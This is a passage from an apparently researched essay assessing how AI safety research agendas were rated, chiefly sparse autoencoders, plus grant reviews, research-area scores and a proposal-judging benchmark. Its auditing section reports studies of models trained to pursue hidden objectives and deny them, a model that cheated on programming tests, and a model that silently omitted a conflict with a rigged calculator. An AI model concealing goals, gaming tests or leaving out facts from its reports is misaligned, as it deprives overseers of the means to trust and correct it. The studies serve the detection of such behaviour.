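The second neuron has the same value for French and for code, but the features distinguish them. The SAE's other half, the decoder, rebuilds the neurons' values from the features. Each unit of "bridge" adds (1, 0), each unit of "French" adds (0, 1), and each unit of "code" adds (0.6, 0.8). Five units of "code" give (3, 4), the original values.

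In a real SAE, training finds all these numbers and nobody specifies the concepts. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, write the standard encoder and decoder as

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the list of activations, h is the list of features, x̂ is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimize

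‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, which penalizes the SAE for using many at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The penalty decides between explanations that fit equally well. Five units of code reproduce (3, 4) exactly, but so do three units of bridge and four of French. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the first explanation and 0.7 for the second, so training favors code. That is the right answer if code is common and French texts about bridges are rare. But a French text about a bridge could produce exactly the same activations, and this SAE would then activate its code feature instead.

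### The early ratings

In October 2023, Anthropic used an SAE to extract readable features from a one-layer language model. In May 2024, it did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers turned this feature up, a technique called steering, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Other features responded to bugs in code, scam emails, and "biding time and hiding strength".

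In *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, guessed that steering would be "absolutely super practically useful". He also thought it very important that SAEs could find things nobody had thought to look for. He noticed that three of the first four features shown concerned physical objects. Anthropic's list of limitations did not cover whether its examples were typical or whether the method was useful in practice.

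The most ambitious hope was "enumerative safety", in which researchers would list every feature in a model and check the list for anything dangerous. The 2024 results already suggested that this would be difficult. The largest SAE had 34 million features, but 65% of them never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Broad features also split into narrower ones as the SAEs got larger, so it was unclear what a complete list would contain.

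Other companies also pursued SAEs. Anthropic (2024) reported in April that its interpretability team had grown to 17 people, a significant fraction of all jobs in the field, and that it expected the team to grow substantially. That spring, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to study the basic science of SAEs and to scale them to larger models. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 in June. The organizers of a reading group session on *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* wrote in their announcement that the technique had scaled "really well."

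Chris Olah, who had advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI, led the work at Anthropic. He told The New York Times that many challenges remained but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock." He still saw obstacles two months later, when he contributed an essay called "The Next Five Hurdles" to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). In 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent advances had opened the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. Aschenbrenner, in his 2023 survey, had expected reverse-engineering networks to be too slow for that.

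### Casper's ten predictions

The most useful early rating came from Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT who had long criticized interpretability research for its lack of practical tests. On May 5, 2024, about two weeks before the Claude paper, he published probabilities for ten things the paper might accomplish. He scored them himself in *EIS XIII* on the day the paper appeared. The page for Manifold's prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* preserves the full list.

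| What the paper might do | Casper's probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people check whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down and observe the effect | 95% | Yes |
| Demonstrate a useful type of task with a hand-picked example | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune a model through its SAE features and beat standard methods | 20% | No |
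| Use an SAE to suppress abilities that did not appear in the SAE's training data | 20% | No |
| Find and fix a harmful behavior that did appear in that data, competitively with other methods | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new flaw that did not appear in that data | 5% | No |
| Detect unusual inputs, such as attacks, by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
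| Make arbitrary edits to a model, not ones chosen to suit the features | 5% | No |

Only the three outcomes Casper considered likely happened. He gave the paper 1 − p points for each success and −p for each failure, which totaled −0.74, and concluded that it had underperformed his expectations. But this score is just the 3 successes minus the 3.74 he expected. If the last seven items were independent, his probabilities implied a 33% chance that none of them would happen, so the paper was a mild disappointment by his numbers.

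The division between the items is more informative than the total. Earlier interpretability papers had already done the first three, as Casper pointed out when he made the predictions. Most of the others would have required SAEs to compete with another method or to work on a problem not chosen to suit them. He called for baselines, the simpler methods that a new method must beat to prove useful. When a reader asked whether steering was already a practical use, Casper answered that nobody had compared SAEs with other ways of changing a model's behavior. A fair test would start with a list of desired changes and then check whether SAEs could make them.

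Mowshowitz thought this was an unreasonable standard for one paper. Casper wanted to know whether SAEs beat the alternatives, while Anthropic was testing whether they worked on a large model. Another reader noted that outsiders could run many of the missing tests but could not train SAEs on Claude. These are good defenses of the paper, but Mowshowitz also expected most of the missing results within a year. The Manifold market was on whether at least eight of the ten would happen by late May 2025 in a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved "no" after its creator invited objections. Mowshowitz's forecast required only four of the remaining seven, so the market's resolution suggests that the forecast was wrong but doesn't prove it.

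Casper also made a harsher claim, that "safety washing", or promoting work as safety research to improve one's reputation, might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety goals. He cited a policy memo from the investment firm a16z that described the opacity of AI models as a solved problem. Several readers replied that a16z was responsible for this falsehood, since Anthropic had repeatedly described what remained to be done. Casper called their points basically fair but thought that sweeping claims in the paper had contributed to the misunderstanding. The failure to produce practical results within a year supports his technical criticism but is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives.

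### Simple probes win

Researchers had no list of a language model's true concepts to compare with an SAE's features, so they mostly measured how well SAEs reconstructed activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) instead tested SAEs in practice, on 113 tasks in which a probe answers a yes-or-no question from a model's activations, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Their probes used only the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, while an ordinary probe uses all the activations. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, probes that use them should be less likely than ordinary ones to learn accidental patterns.

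To measure the practical benefit of SAE probes, they imagined a researcher with five standard methods, including logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. For each task, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data, then scores it on new examples. The score, AUC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. They then added SAE probes to the options and measured whether the scores improved.

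With plenty of data, the researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected this, so they made the tasks harder by reducing the training set to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, and giving up to half the examples wrong labels. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

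One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, with test sentences in a different language. The SAE had a feature for mentions of living rooms, but the probe also relied on less relevant features, including one for materials in scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant feature raised the score by 0.024. This also helped on a second task, but the probe needed all eight of its features for a third, identifying politicians.

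Kantamneni and colleagues, who later wrote that they had "really wanted SAEs to win", found that several apparent successes shrank or disappeared when they improved the baselines. Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used features from the whole text instead of only its last token. When the team tested this method, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could also use the whole text. The team also used SAE features to find mislabeled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, then found the same errors with logistic regression.

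Google DeepMind's team published its own results in March 2025. Neel Nanda, who led the team, and a colleague had also worked on the 113-task study, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. The team trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. The 3,850 test examples used different jailbreaks from the 4,046 training examples. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to put a dangerous sentence in capital letters.

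The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature matched it. Probes with five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred less well to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations helped but did not close the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe scored lower than one trained on the original activations, by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded information the probe needed.

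This comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs. Before the final test, an SAE feature for question marks had revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed this and similar flaws in the data, which probably improved the linear probe as well.

The team decided to give SAE research lower priority and suspected that the field had invested somewhat too much in it. The team did not call SAEs useless or rule out returning to them. It moved toward comparing a model before and after training, studying models built to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length.

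### What did the probing results show?

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, disagreed with how the DeepMind team presented these results. Supporters had made two main claims for SAEs, that they represent concepts crisply and break down a model's activations completely. Marks argued that the probing experiments tested neither. He said even a perfect SAE might not help a probe generalize, because a classifier built from a few sensible concepts may not work better on new data than one that uses everything. If such a classifier does not work better, he considered that a limitation of interpretability in general. He still thought the negative results were valuable.

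Nanda replied that the probing experiments alone had not changed his mind. Several other practical uses had failed, including removing dangerous knowledge from models. SAEs had many known faults, such as missing features and features that did not activate when they should. The few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. If SAEs were so good, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". He also considered the size of the gap a bad sign, regardless of whether the SAEs had missed the concept of harmful intent or the model had no such concept.

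Marks accepted much of this but argued that faults in reconstruction count against SAEs specifically, while the success of an even simpler method often shows that the task never needed interpretability. In one example from his own work, a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies had learned to rely on gender, and Marks and his colleagues used SAE features to remove that reliance without data that separated gender from profession. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. This made Marks less confident that the method would work on harder cases, but it did not weaken the argument that some problems have no such shortcut. Telling ELK's honest reporter from its human simulator may be one such problem.

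Marks seems right that a failed probe can't show that an SAE has the wrong features. The DeepMind team admitted that it had become less sure whether even an ideal SAE should win. But its experiment on reconstructed activations does bear on completeness, because it shows that useful information was missing. Nanda's combination of evidence also seems sufficient for his team to decide what to work on next. Those who had hoped for a complete list of features had the most reason to change their minds. Marks said he had never hoped for one and had treated SAEs as a fancy form of clustering, which sorts similar activations into groups.

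Later studies tested the main claims more directly. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a benchmark that uses an artificial model with 16,000 known features, because the true concepts in real models aren't known. The best SAE scored 0.88 out of 1 at detecting these features, while logistic regression scored 0.97. The SAE had no labels, unlike logistic regression, and the test was deliberately difficult, so 0.88 is a respectable result, but it is well short of a perfect decomposition.

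The choice of features also depends partly on chance. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Paulo and Belrose found that retraining the same SAE from different random starting values produces only about 30% of the same features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with one half set to random values and only the other half trained. In the bridge example, this would be like choosing the three decoder patterns at random and training only the encoder. With five features per probe, these partly random SAEs came within 3–8% of fully trained ones. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training discovers a model's one true set of concepts.

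Readable features are not necessarily useful. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs and ranked them by how easily a language model could describe their features and by how well those features steered behavior. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more readable one steered better only about 65% of the time. The relationship disappeared among the features that steered best.

### Auditing models

Supporters and critics agreed that SAEs might help people form hypotheses about a model's behavior. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams then tried to discover this hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded, partly by finding SAE features that were active on training documents that revealed the objective. The team that could only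 talk to the model failed. But Marks, who led the experiment, noted that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning also worked well.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested such tools on a larger scale. They gave 56 models hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model using different tools. With conversation alone, it identified the behavior 35.5% of the time. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The best tool overall used another AI to write many unfinished texts for the model to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0% without examining the model's internals.

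SAEs helped with some models that had learned to be skeptical of AI regulation, though other tools helped more. Features related to government and regulation led the investigator to ask about those topics.

| Tool added to conversation | Runs that found the bias against regulation |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 |
| SAE | 8 of 16 |
| Activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about activations) | 14 of 16 |
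| Automated prompts that supply the first words of the model's answer | 15 of 16 |
| Automated text completion | 15 of 16 |

Investigators sometimes missed the right conclusion even when an SAE gave them good clues. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. Its SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same difficulty with other tools, so the investigators are partly at fault, and more capable ones might get more out of SAEs.

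Anthropic has since developed a tool that replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Kantamneni had joined Anthropic by then, and Marks also worked on the project. The team audited the model with the hidden objective again, this time using an AI auditor and tools that had not been trained on the revealing documents. The new tool helped the auditor find the objective, but SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. The SAEs had features for individual habits, such as the chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

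An earlier SAE had helped with the same model, but its training data included the revealing documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that SAEs may partly work as an elaborate way to search training data. Their own tool also has serious flaws. It often produces false details about the model's input text, and it gave no advantage when the auditor could search only the part of the training data that contained the documents.

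SAEs still helped check the new tool's explanations. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492, but reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The new tool's explanation suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers then traced the influence of SAE features and found a feature for "ends in 91" that was active while Claude read the question and later outweighed another for "ends in 92".

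### Could the tests have come earlier?

The comparisons that changed opinions appeared about a year and a half after Anthropic's first SAE paper, and there were some good reasons for the delay. A one-layer model cannot detect harmful intent well enough for a meaningful test. Kantamneni and colleagues depended on SAEs that Google DeepMind and another group released in 2024 for larger open models, and training such SAEs from scratch is expensive.

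A smaller test was possible in 2023. Linear probes were already years old, and researchers had compared contrast-consistent search with one when they introduced it in 2022. Anyone with an SAE for a small open model could have compared it with logistic regression on simple questions, such as whether a sentence is in French. Researchers could also have used existing tools to train the same SAE twice or set half of it to random values.

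Kantamneni and colleagues later found that newer SAE designs were not significantly better for probing, so a test in 2023 would probably have given much the same result. Supporters could reasonably have blamed a poor result at the time on the method's immaturity, but researchers could have used the test to judge whether the next year's changes to SAEs had any practical benefit.

Researchers used individual neurons as a baseline from the start, but to answer a different question. They found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons, which is what they needed to show about superposition. The 2024 paper discussed probes mainly to explain why SAEs might be better, since an SAE needs training only once per model and can find unexpected things. Meanwhile, researchers could steadily reduce reconstruction error. In Carlsmith's terms, SAE research looked like "number go up" work, but nobody had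 established that reconstruction error measured what people wanted.

Anyone rating a new method should ask what it lets people do that simpler methods don't, and have someone try hard to make the simpler methods work. Even careful researchers overrated SAEs because they compared them with weak baselines. SAE probes looked good on whole texts until researchers built ordinary probes that also used the whole text. SAE features looked necessary for removing gender until someone showed that deleting the gendered words also worked.

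### The four tests

The experiments have mostly held up. SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons, and steering with them changes a model's behavior. The broader interpretation that these features are a model's basic concepts has held up poorly, because many of them change from one training run to the next. The negative results on probing appeared in two families of models.

Before the 2024 paper, Casper warned that no one had shown that SAEs could compete with other techniques, which proved to be the main obstacle. He was unusually specific, assigning probabilities to particular tests, and he correctly predicted which ones the paper would pass. He did not predict the reasons SAEs would fall short, such as the information lost in reconstruction. He also thought SAEs might provide useful clues, and most of the field now holds roughly that view.

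Researchers have used SAEs widely. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* still called them a valuable tool and presented a new variety that averages over each turn of a conversation. Researchers also use them outside safety research, as in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). But much of this use came from researchers studying SAEs themselves, so it is better evidence of the agenda's popularity than of the tool's usefulness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that SAEs and related tools have taught the company a great deal, but that their outputs are still complex.

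There is little evidence so far that SAEs make very capable AI safer. Researchers have not produced a complete list of any large model's features, and in the audits of 2026 other tools usually found planted problems more often than SAEs did. Those problems came from narrow training that may leave unusually clear traces, so the audits may not show which tools would work best on goals a model developed on its own. SAEs could still be useful if future models learn to mislead people who question them, because the most successful tools in AuditBench depend on what a model writes.

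## Ratings made in bulk: grants, scores and research proposals

Sparse autoencoders and the other five agendas became famous enough for people to reassess them, but people seldom reassess ordinary grants and proposals. Records that cover many projects give a better idea of how raters do in ordinary cases, although each record uses a different standard of success.

### Twenty-three grants

The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants to projects that might improve the long-run future, including work on AI risk. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) looked up what had become of the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019.

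| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, or 11 of 17 (65%) without the six unknown cases. Sempere described the outcome as "a 30 to 40% success rate" and found it intuitively disappointing, but both figures are higher than that. The closest match is the 41% of the money that went to the 11 successful grants. That share is lower because the grants with little information were larger than average.

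The true rate for these grants probably lies between 48% and 65%. Sempere relied on brief searches of Google and two web forums. When he followed up on some of the grantees he couldn't find, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to locate, so counting every unknown as a failure would be too harsh. But people with nothing to show also have little to post, so ignoring the unknowns is probably too generous. Sempere also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a possible conflict of interest.

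A grant counted as successful if it achieved its stated purpose or something of similar value. For example, the fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, but noted that its real value depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, which is hard to measure.

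Readers drew different conclusions from the table. One noted that six grants beat expectations and six fell short, which suggests that the fund had realistic expectations. Another thought that so many successes meant the fund was taking too few risks. A third noted that nearly all the benefit could have come from a single grant, in which case the number of successes would be a poor measure of whether the money was well spent.

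Most of these grants were also not for alignment research. In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants (a different set from the 23 Sempere assessed), totaling $923,150. About six of them, worth $220,000, paid directly for technical alignment research. These went to four individual researchers, MIRI, and Ought, a nonprofit that tries out alignment ideas in real applications. Other grants paid for a biosecurity summit, a forecasting website, and copies of a Harry Potter fan novel for participants in mathematics olympiads.

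Some grants for alignment research reflected a fund manager's confidence in the researcher more than in the research. Oliver Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on ways to limit how much an AI changes its surroundings. Habryka thought this work was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. He supported the grant because he admired how Turner had taught himself the field and published his ideas early to get criticism, and because other researchers whose judgment he trusted were excited about the work. Another fund manager recommended three researchers partly because he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. If these grants succeeded, that would mainly show that the fund could recognize promising people. Open Philanthropy's grant to Russell's center seems to show the same about Open Philanthropy.

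Sempere found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. A colleague who read the private, grant-by-grant version of the review said that few results were surprising and that people who had produced value before tended to do so again. This pattern is useful to a funder, but it doesn't help much in judging an agenda that nobody has worked on yet.

The review did not follow rejected applicants, so it cannot show whether the fund chose well. Suppose 65% of funded projects succeed. The table would look the same whether 65% or only 20% of the rejected projects would have succeeded with the same money. At 65%, the fund could have chosen at random and saved its managers' time, whereas 20% would mean the managers were very good judges.

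### Scores for whole research areas

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), AI researcher Andrew Critch gave each of ten research areas a score out of 10 for how much new work in it would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He called the scores "entirely subjective". He also rated how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He considered an area neglected if it lacked adequate technical progress, even if it was getting plenty of attention.

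| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave preference learning, which includes the 2017 work on human feedback, one of the two lowest scores because he expected companies to use it mainly to make products that people want to buy. He thought this would speed up the release of powerful AI and leave less time to negotiate treaties about it. He also worried that preference learning was about to take off, as deep learning had after 2011. Habryka's main complaint in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was much the same, but Critch's version is better evidence of foresight because he published it two years before ChatGPT appeared.

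His forecasts for the other two agendas are also holding up fairly well. He estimated that about half of all progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI and expected little growth at universities. MIRI has since ended its agent foundations team, so his score of 7 out of 10 may even be too low. He expected companies to invest in interpretability because it would help them develop products. Interest grew enormously, but he was forecasting technical progress. The record of sparse autoencoders suggests that interpretability is still far from deserving a 2, though the forecast has a few years left to run.

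The helpfulness scores are much harder to check. Critch believed that most of the risk would come from the way many AI systems, companies and governments interact, even if each system does what its owner wants. Making individual systems obey their users would then help little and might make things worse. He also thought it was important to understand agents precisely, because society will repeat some AI operations a million times. To be even 55% sure that none of those repetitions causes a disaster, each would have to be 99.99994% safe.

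Christiano answered with a simple argument for alignment research. AI systems may end up trying to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if the systems are much more capable than people. This is less likely if developers can better control what their systems try to do. He asked which step Critch rejected.

Critch and Christiano came closest to identifying a crux when they discussed robustness, the study of systems that keep working when conditions change, which also scored 1. If a company releases a product as soon as it works 99% of the time, a new method for making products more robust lets the company release it sooner, but customers still get a product that fails 1% of the time. Critch confirmed that he was more or less assuming companies behave this way. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, so the same method would lead them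 to release something more reliable. Evidence about how companies behave could bear on this disagreement, but readers couldn't tell from a score of 1 out of 10 that the disagreement depended on that question.

Shah thought preference learning would help even if Critch was right about the risks. Critch wanted researchers to prepare for the demands that governments and the public would make of AI companies. Shah expected many of these demands to be vague requests for properties such as fairness, which developers could meet by learning from examples of what people consider fair. Filan objected that many demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective, for example when established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors.

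Critch therefore predicted well which areas would grow, and his reasons were often right. Nobody can yet tell whether preference learning deserved its score of 1 or interpretability its score of 8. Casper's predictions about sparse autoencoders were easier to score because he named particular experiments.

### Voting again a year later

LessWrong readers vote on posts, and the total of those votes is a post's karma. At the end of each year, readers nominate, review and vote again on posts from the year before. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, readers nominated 662 of that year's 6,264 posts. Of these, 209 received at least one written review and a positive vote total, and the site selected 50 as its best.

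In the first such review, which covered 2018, the correlation between a post's karma and its score in the later vote was 0.36, or 0.43 excluding one post that readers had heavily downvoted because of its author. A correlation of 0.43 means that karma accounts for about 18% of the variation in later scores. On the Effective Altruism Forum, after a vote covering about a decade of posts, the correlation between a post's rank in the vote and its rank by karma was 0.47.

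Readers seem to have changed their minds, though probably less than these figures suggest. The 2018 comparison included only 74 posts, all of them nominated. Correlations tend to be weaker when the worst cases are missing, just as height predicts success in basketball less well among professionals than among the general public. Karma might also have been most misleading for the most popular posts. One reader saw a clear relationship up to about 150 karma and little above that, perhaps because people vote for posts that already have many votes. Another thought the relationship was good throughout, except for three posts at the top.

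The later vote is also not an independent check. Many of the same people take part, and they are more likely to have read posts that were popular the first time. The first review had only 59 voters. The review of 2022 posts had 333, but *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* shows that the 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma cast 56% of the votes.

Popularity is a poor guide to which posts will make the final list of 50. *The LessWrong Team was selling dollars for 86 cents* describes a program that opens a prediction market on whether a post will make the list once it reaches 100 karma. Each market starts at 14%, so a bet against the post costs 86 cents and pays a dollar if the post misses. As the title implies, this looked like a bargain to people who expected nearly all of these posts to miss.

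The review shows which posts readers still found valuable, but not whether they thought the posts were right or whether the claims came true. Readers put Critch's post on the 2020 list even though Christiano, Shah and others had disputed its scores in the comments. An editor who had featured the post earlier praised its thoroughness and how it organized the subject, but wasn't sure which points to endorse.

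### How often do safety researchers agree?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often alignment researchers agree about new proposals. They wanted to test whether AI can judge such proposals and needed reliable human answers for comparison.

The team started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what question might have prompted each one, and the team added some questions of its own. Claude then used 45 of these questions to write 135 new proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four of them reading the proposals for each question. Each group of four first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The researchers also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

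Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had taken no part in that researcher's discussion. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
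| All judgments together | 53% | 49% |

The rise from 53% to 68% depends on both discussion and counting only confident judgments. When all judgments counted, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among confident judgments, it was 59% before discussion and 68% after. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the conversations seem to have done more than cancel out random errors. But fewer than a fifth of the judgments after discussion were confident, and in a breakdown by person, one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 that counted. That researcher's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%.

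The team needed many more pairs of proposals with a clear winner to create a benchmark. It compared proposals written for both the same question and different questions. It kept only the pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For proposals written for different questions, requiring this gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 remaining pairs, so the team allowed each proposal to appear at most ten times, which left 92 pairs.

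Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team estimated agreement by comparing scores from different researchers. Suppose the original researcher preferred A to B, two others gave A scores of 4 and 2, and another two gave B scores of 3 and 1. If the team picks one score for each proposal at random, A scores higher in three of the four combinations (4 against 3, 4 against 1, and 2 against 1), so agreement on this pair is 75%. Across the benchmark, the average was 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

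The 77% figure covers only cases where a researcher saw a large difference and felt sure of it, but funders also have to decide about the other cases. For a researcher choosing alone between two proposals, the 53% figure, barely better than chance, is more realistic.

### What divided them

The team recorded the discussions and used an AI to sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they gave different weights to a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. The rest came from confusing text, unclear questions or other causes.

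Conversation can easily correct a misreading, but it is less likely to settle what an experiment will find. Much of the dispute over Critch's scores was also about what would happen and what was most important, so his critics would probably still have disagreed with him even after a week of discussion.

The researchers also spent only about six minutes reading and scoring each proposal, and four minutes discussing it. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that anyone could form a considered opinion so quickly. The proposals were probably also harder to judge than usual, because one AI had written them all and several answered the same question.

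A small blind trial suggests that quick review has trouble with human proposals as well. In December 2025, the team entered two AI-written proposals, chosen from 40, in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. The middling rank could mean that the proposal was decent or that the selectors couldn't tell whether it was, and the team suspects both.

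### Why the best model scored 60%

Most of the AI models did about as well as chance. The best, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so this is only narrowly better than chance. Fable 5 improved with more time to reason, from 48% at its lowest setting.

Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs with different questions but only 60% overall, so it must have been right on only about four of the other 18, much worse than guessing. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Reversing the order of the two proposals also changed some models' estimates by up to 25 points.

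The comparison with people is not quite even. A commenter noted that the researchers could discuss their scores and the models couldn't, and that the researchers' agreement was near chance before those discussions. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their scores. He thought that more reasoning time should help a model at least as much as a simulated conversation.

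A more basic problem is that the benchmark measures whether a model picks the same proposals as certain researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to find out which were better. Given examples of the researchers' choices, models often just selected for techniques that particular researchers liked, which can raise a model's score without making it better at judging research.

Some evidence suggests that the researchers and the models favored different qualities in the proposals. The team asked the models to compare the proposals for importance and novelty. Fable 5's preferences had a correlation of 0.75 with its ratings of importance and only 0.12 with its ratings of novelty. The researchers' choices had a correlation of 0.23 with importance and 0.36 with novelty. These ratings are a model's opinions, so the researchers may have had a better sense of what was important. But if Fable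 5 was right about importance, some of the preferences counted as its errors were good advice.

This would matter less if the researchers' past judgments had been reliable. In October 2023, many experienced interpretability researchers would probably have preferred a proposal to build larger sparse autoencoders over one to compare them with linear probes. They might have agreed with each other 90% of the time, and an AI trained to match them would have learned the same mistake.

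### Evidence from other fields

Reviewers in other fields also have trouble agreeing on which research is good. The two NeurIPS committees mentioned earlier agreed on 77% of papers, the same figure as in the safety benchmark, but they would have agreed on about 62.5% by chance, which is higher than in the benchmark. It is fairer to compare how far each group got from chance to perfect agreement. The committees got 39% of the way (14.5 of 37.5 percentage points), while the safety researchers got 6% of the way with their first judgments and 54% on the final pairs. The 6% is the more relevant comparison because the committees had to decide on every paper, including the borderline ones. But the committees also had several reviewers, hours to spend on each paper and finished results to read, so safety researchers may be no worse at judging research under the same conditions.

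Agreement is only useful if the ratings also predict something. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first NeurIPS experiment in 2014, checked seven years later how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones.

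Studies of medical research grants have found similar results. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. When reviewers' scores were worse by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the funded projects received 15% fewer citations, even after allowing for the applicants' track records. A year later, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalyzed the grants that had scored in the top 20% and found that the scores did little to distinguish the more productive ones. Reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones on average, but their scores help less when money is short and funders have to choose among the strong ones.

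These studies share some of the weaknesses of Sempere's review. The medical studies cover only applications that received money, so they can't show what the rejected ones would have achieved. Judged by citations, sparse autoencoders would have looked like an outstanding investment, but citations measure only whether other researchers used the work, not whether it was correct or did any good.

### Scoring choices by their results

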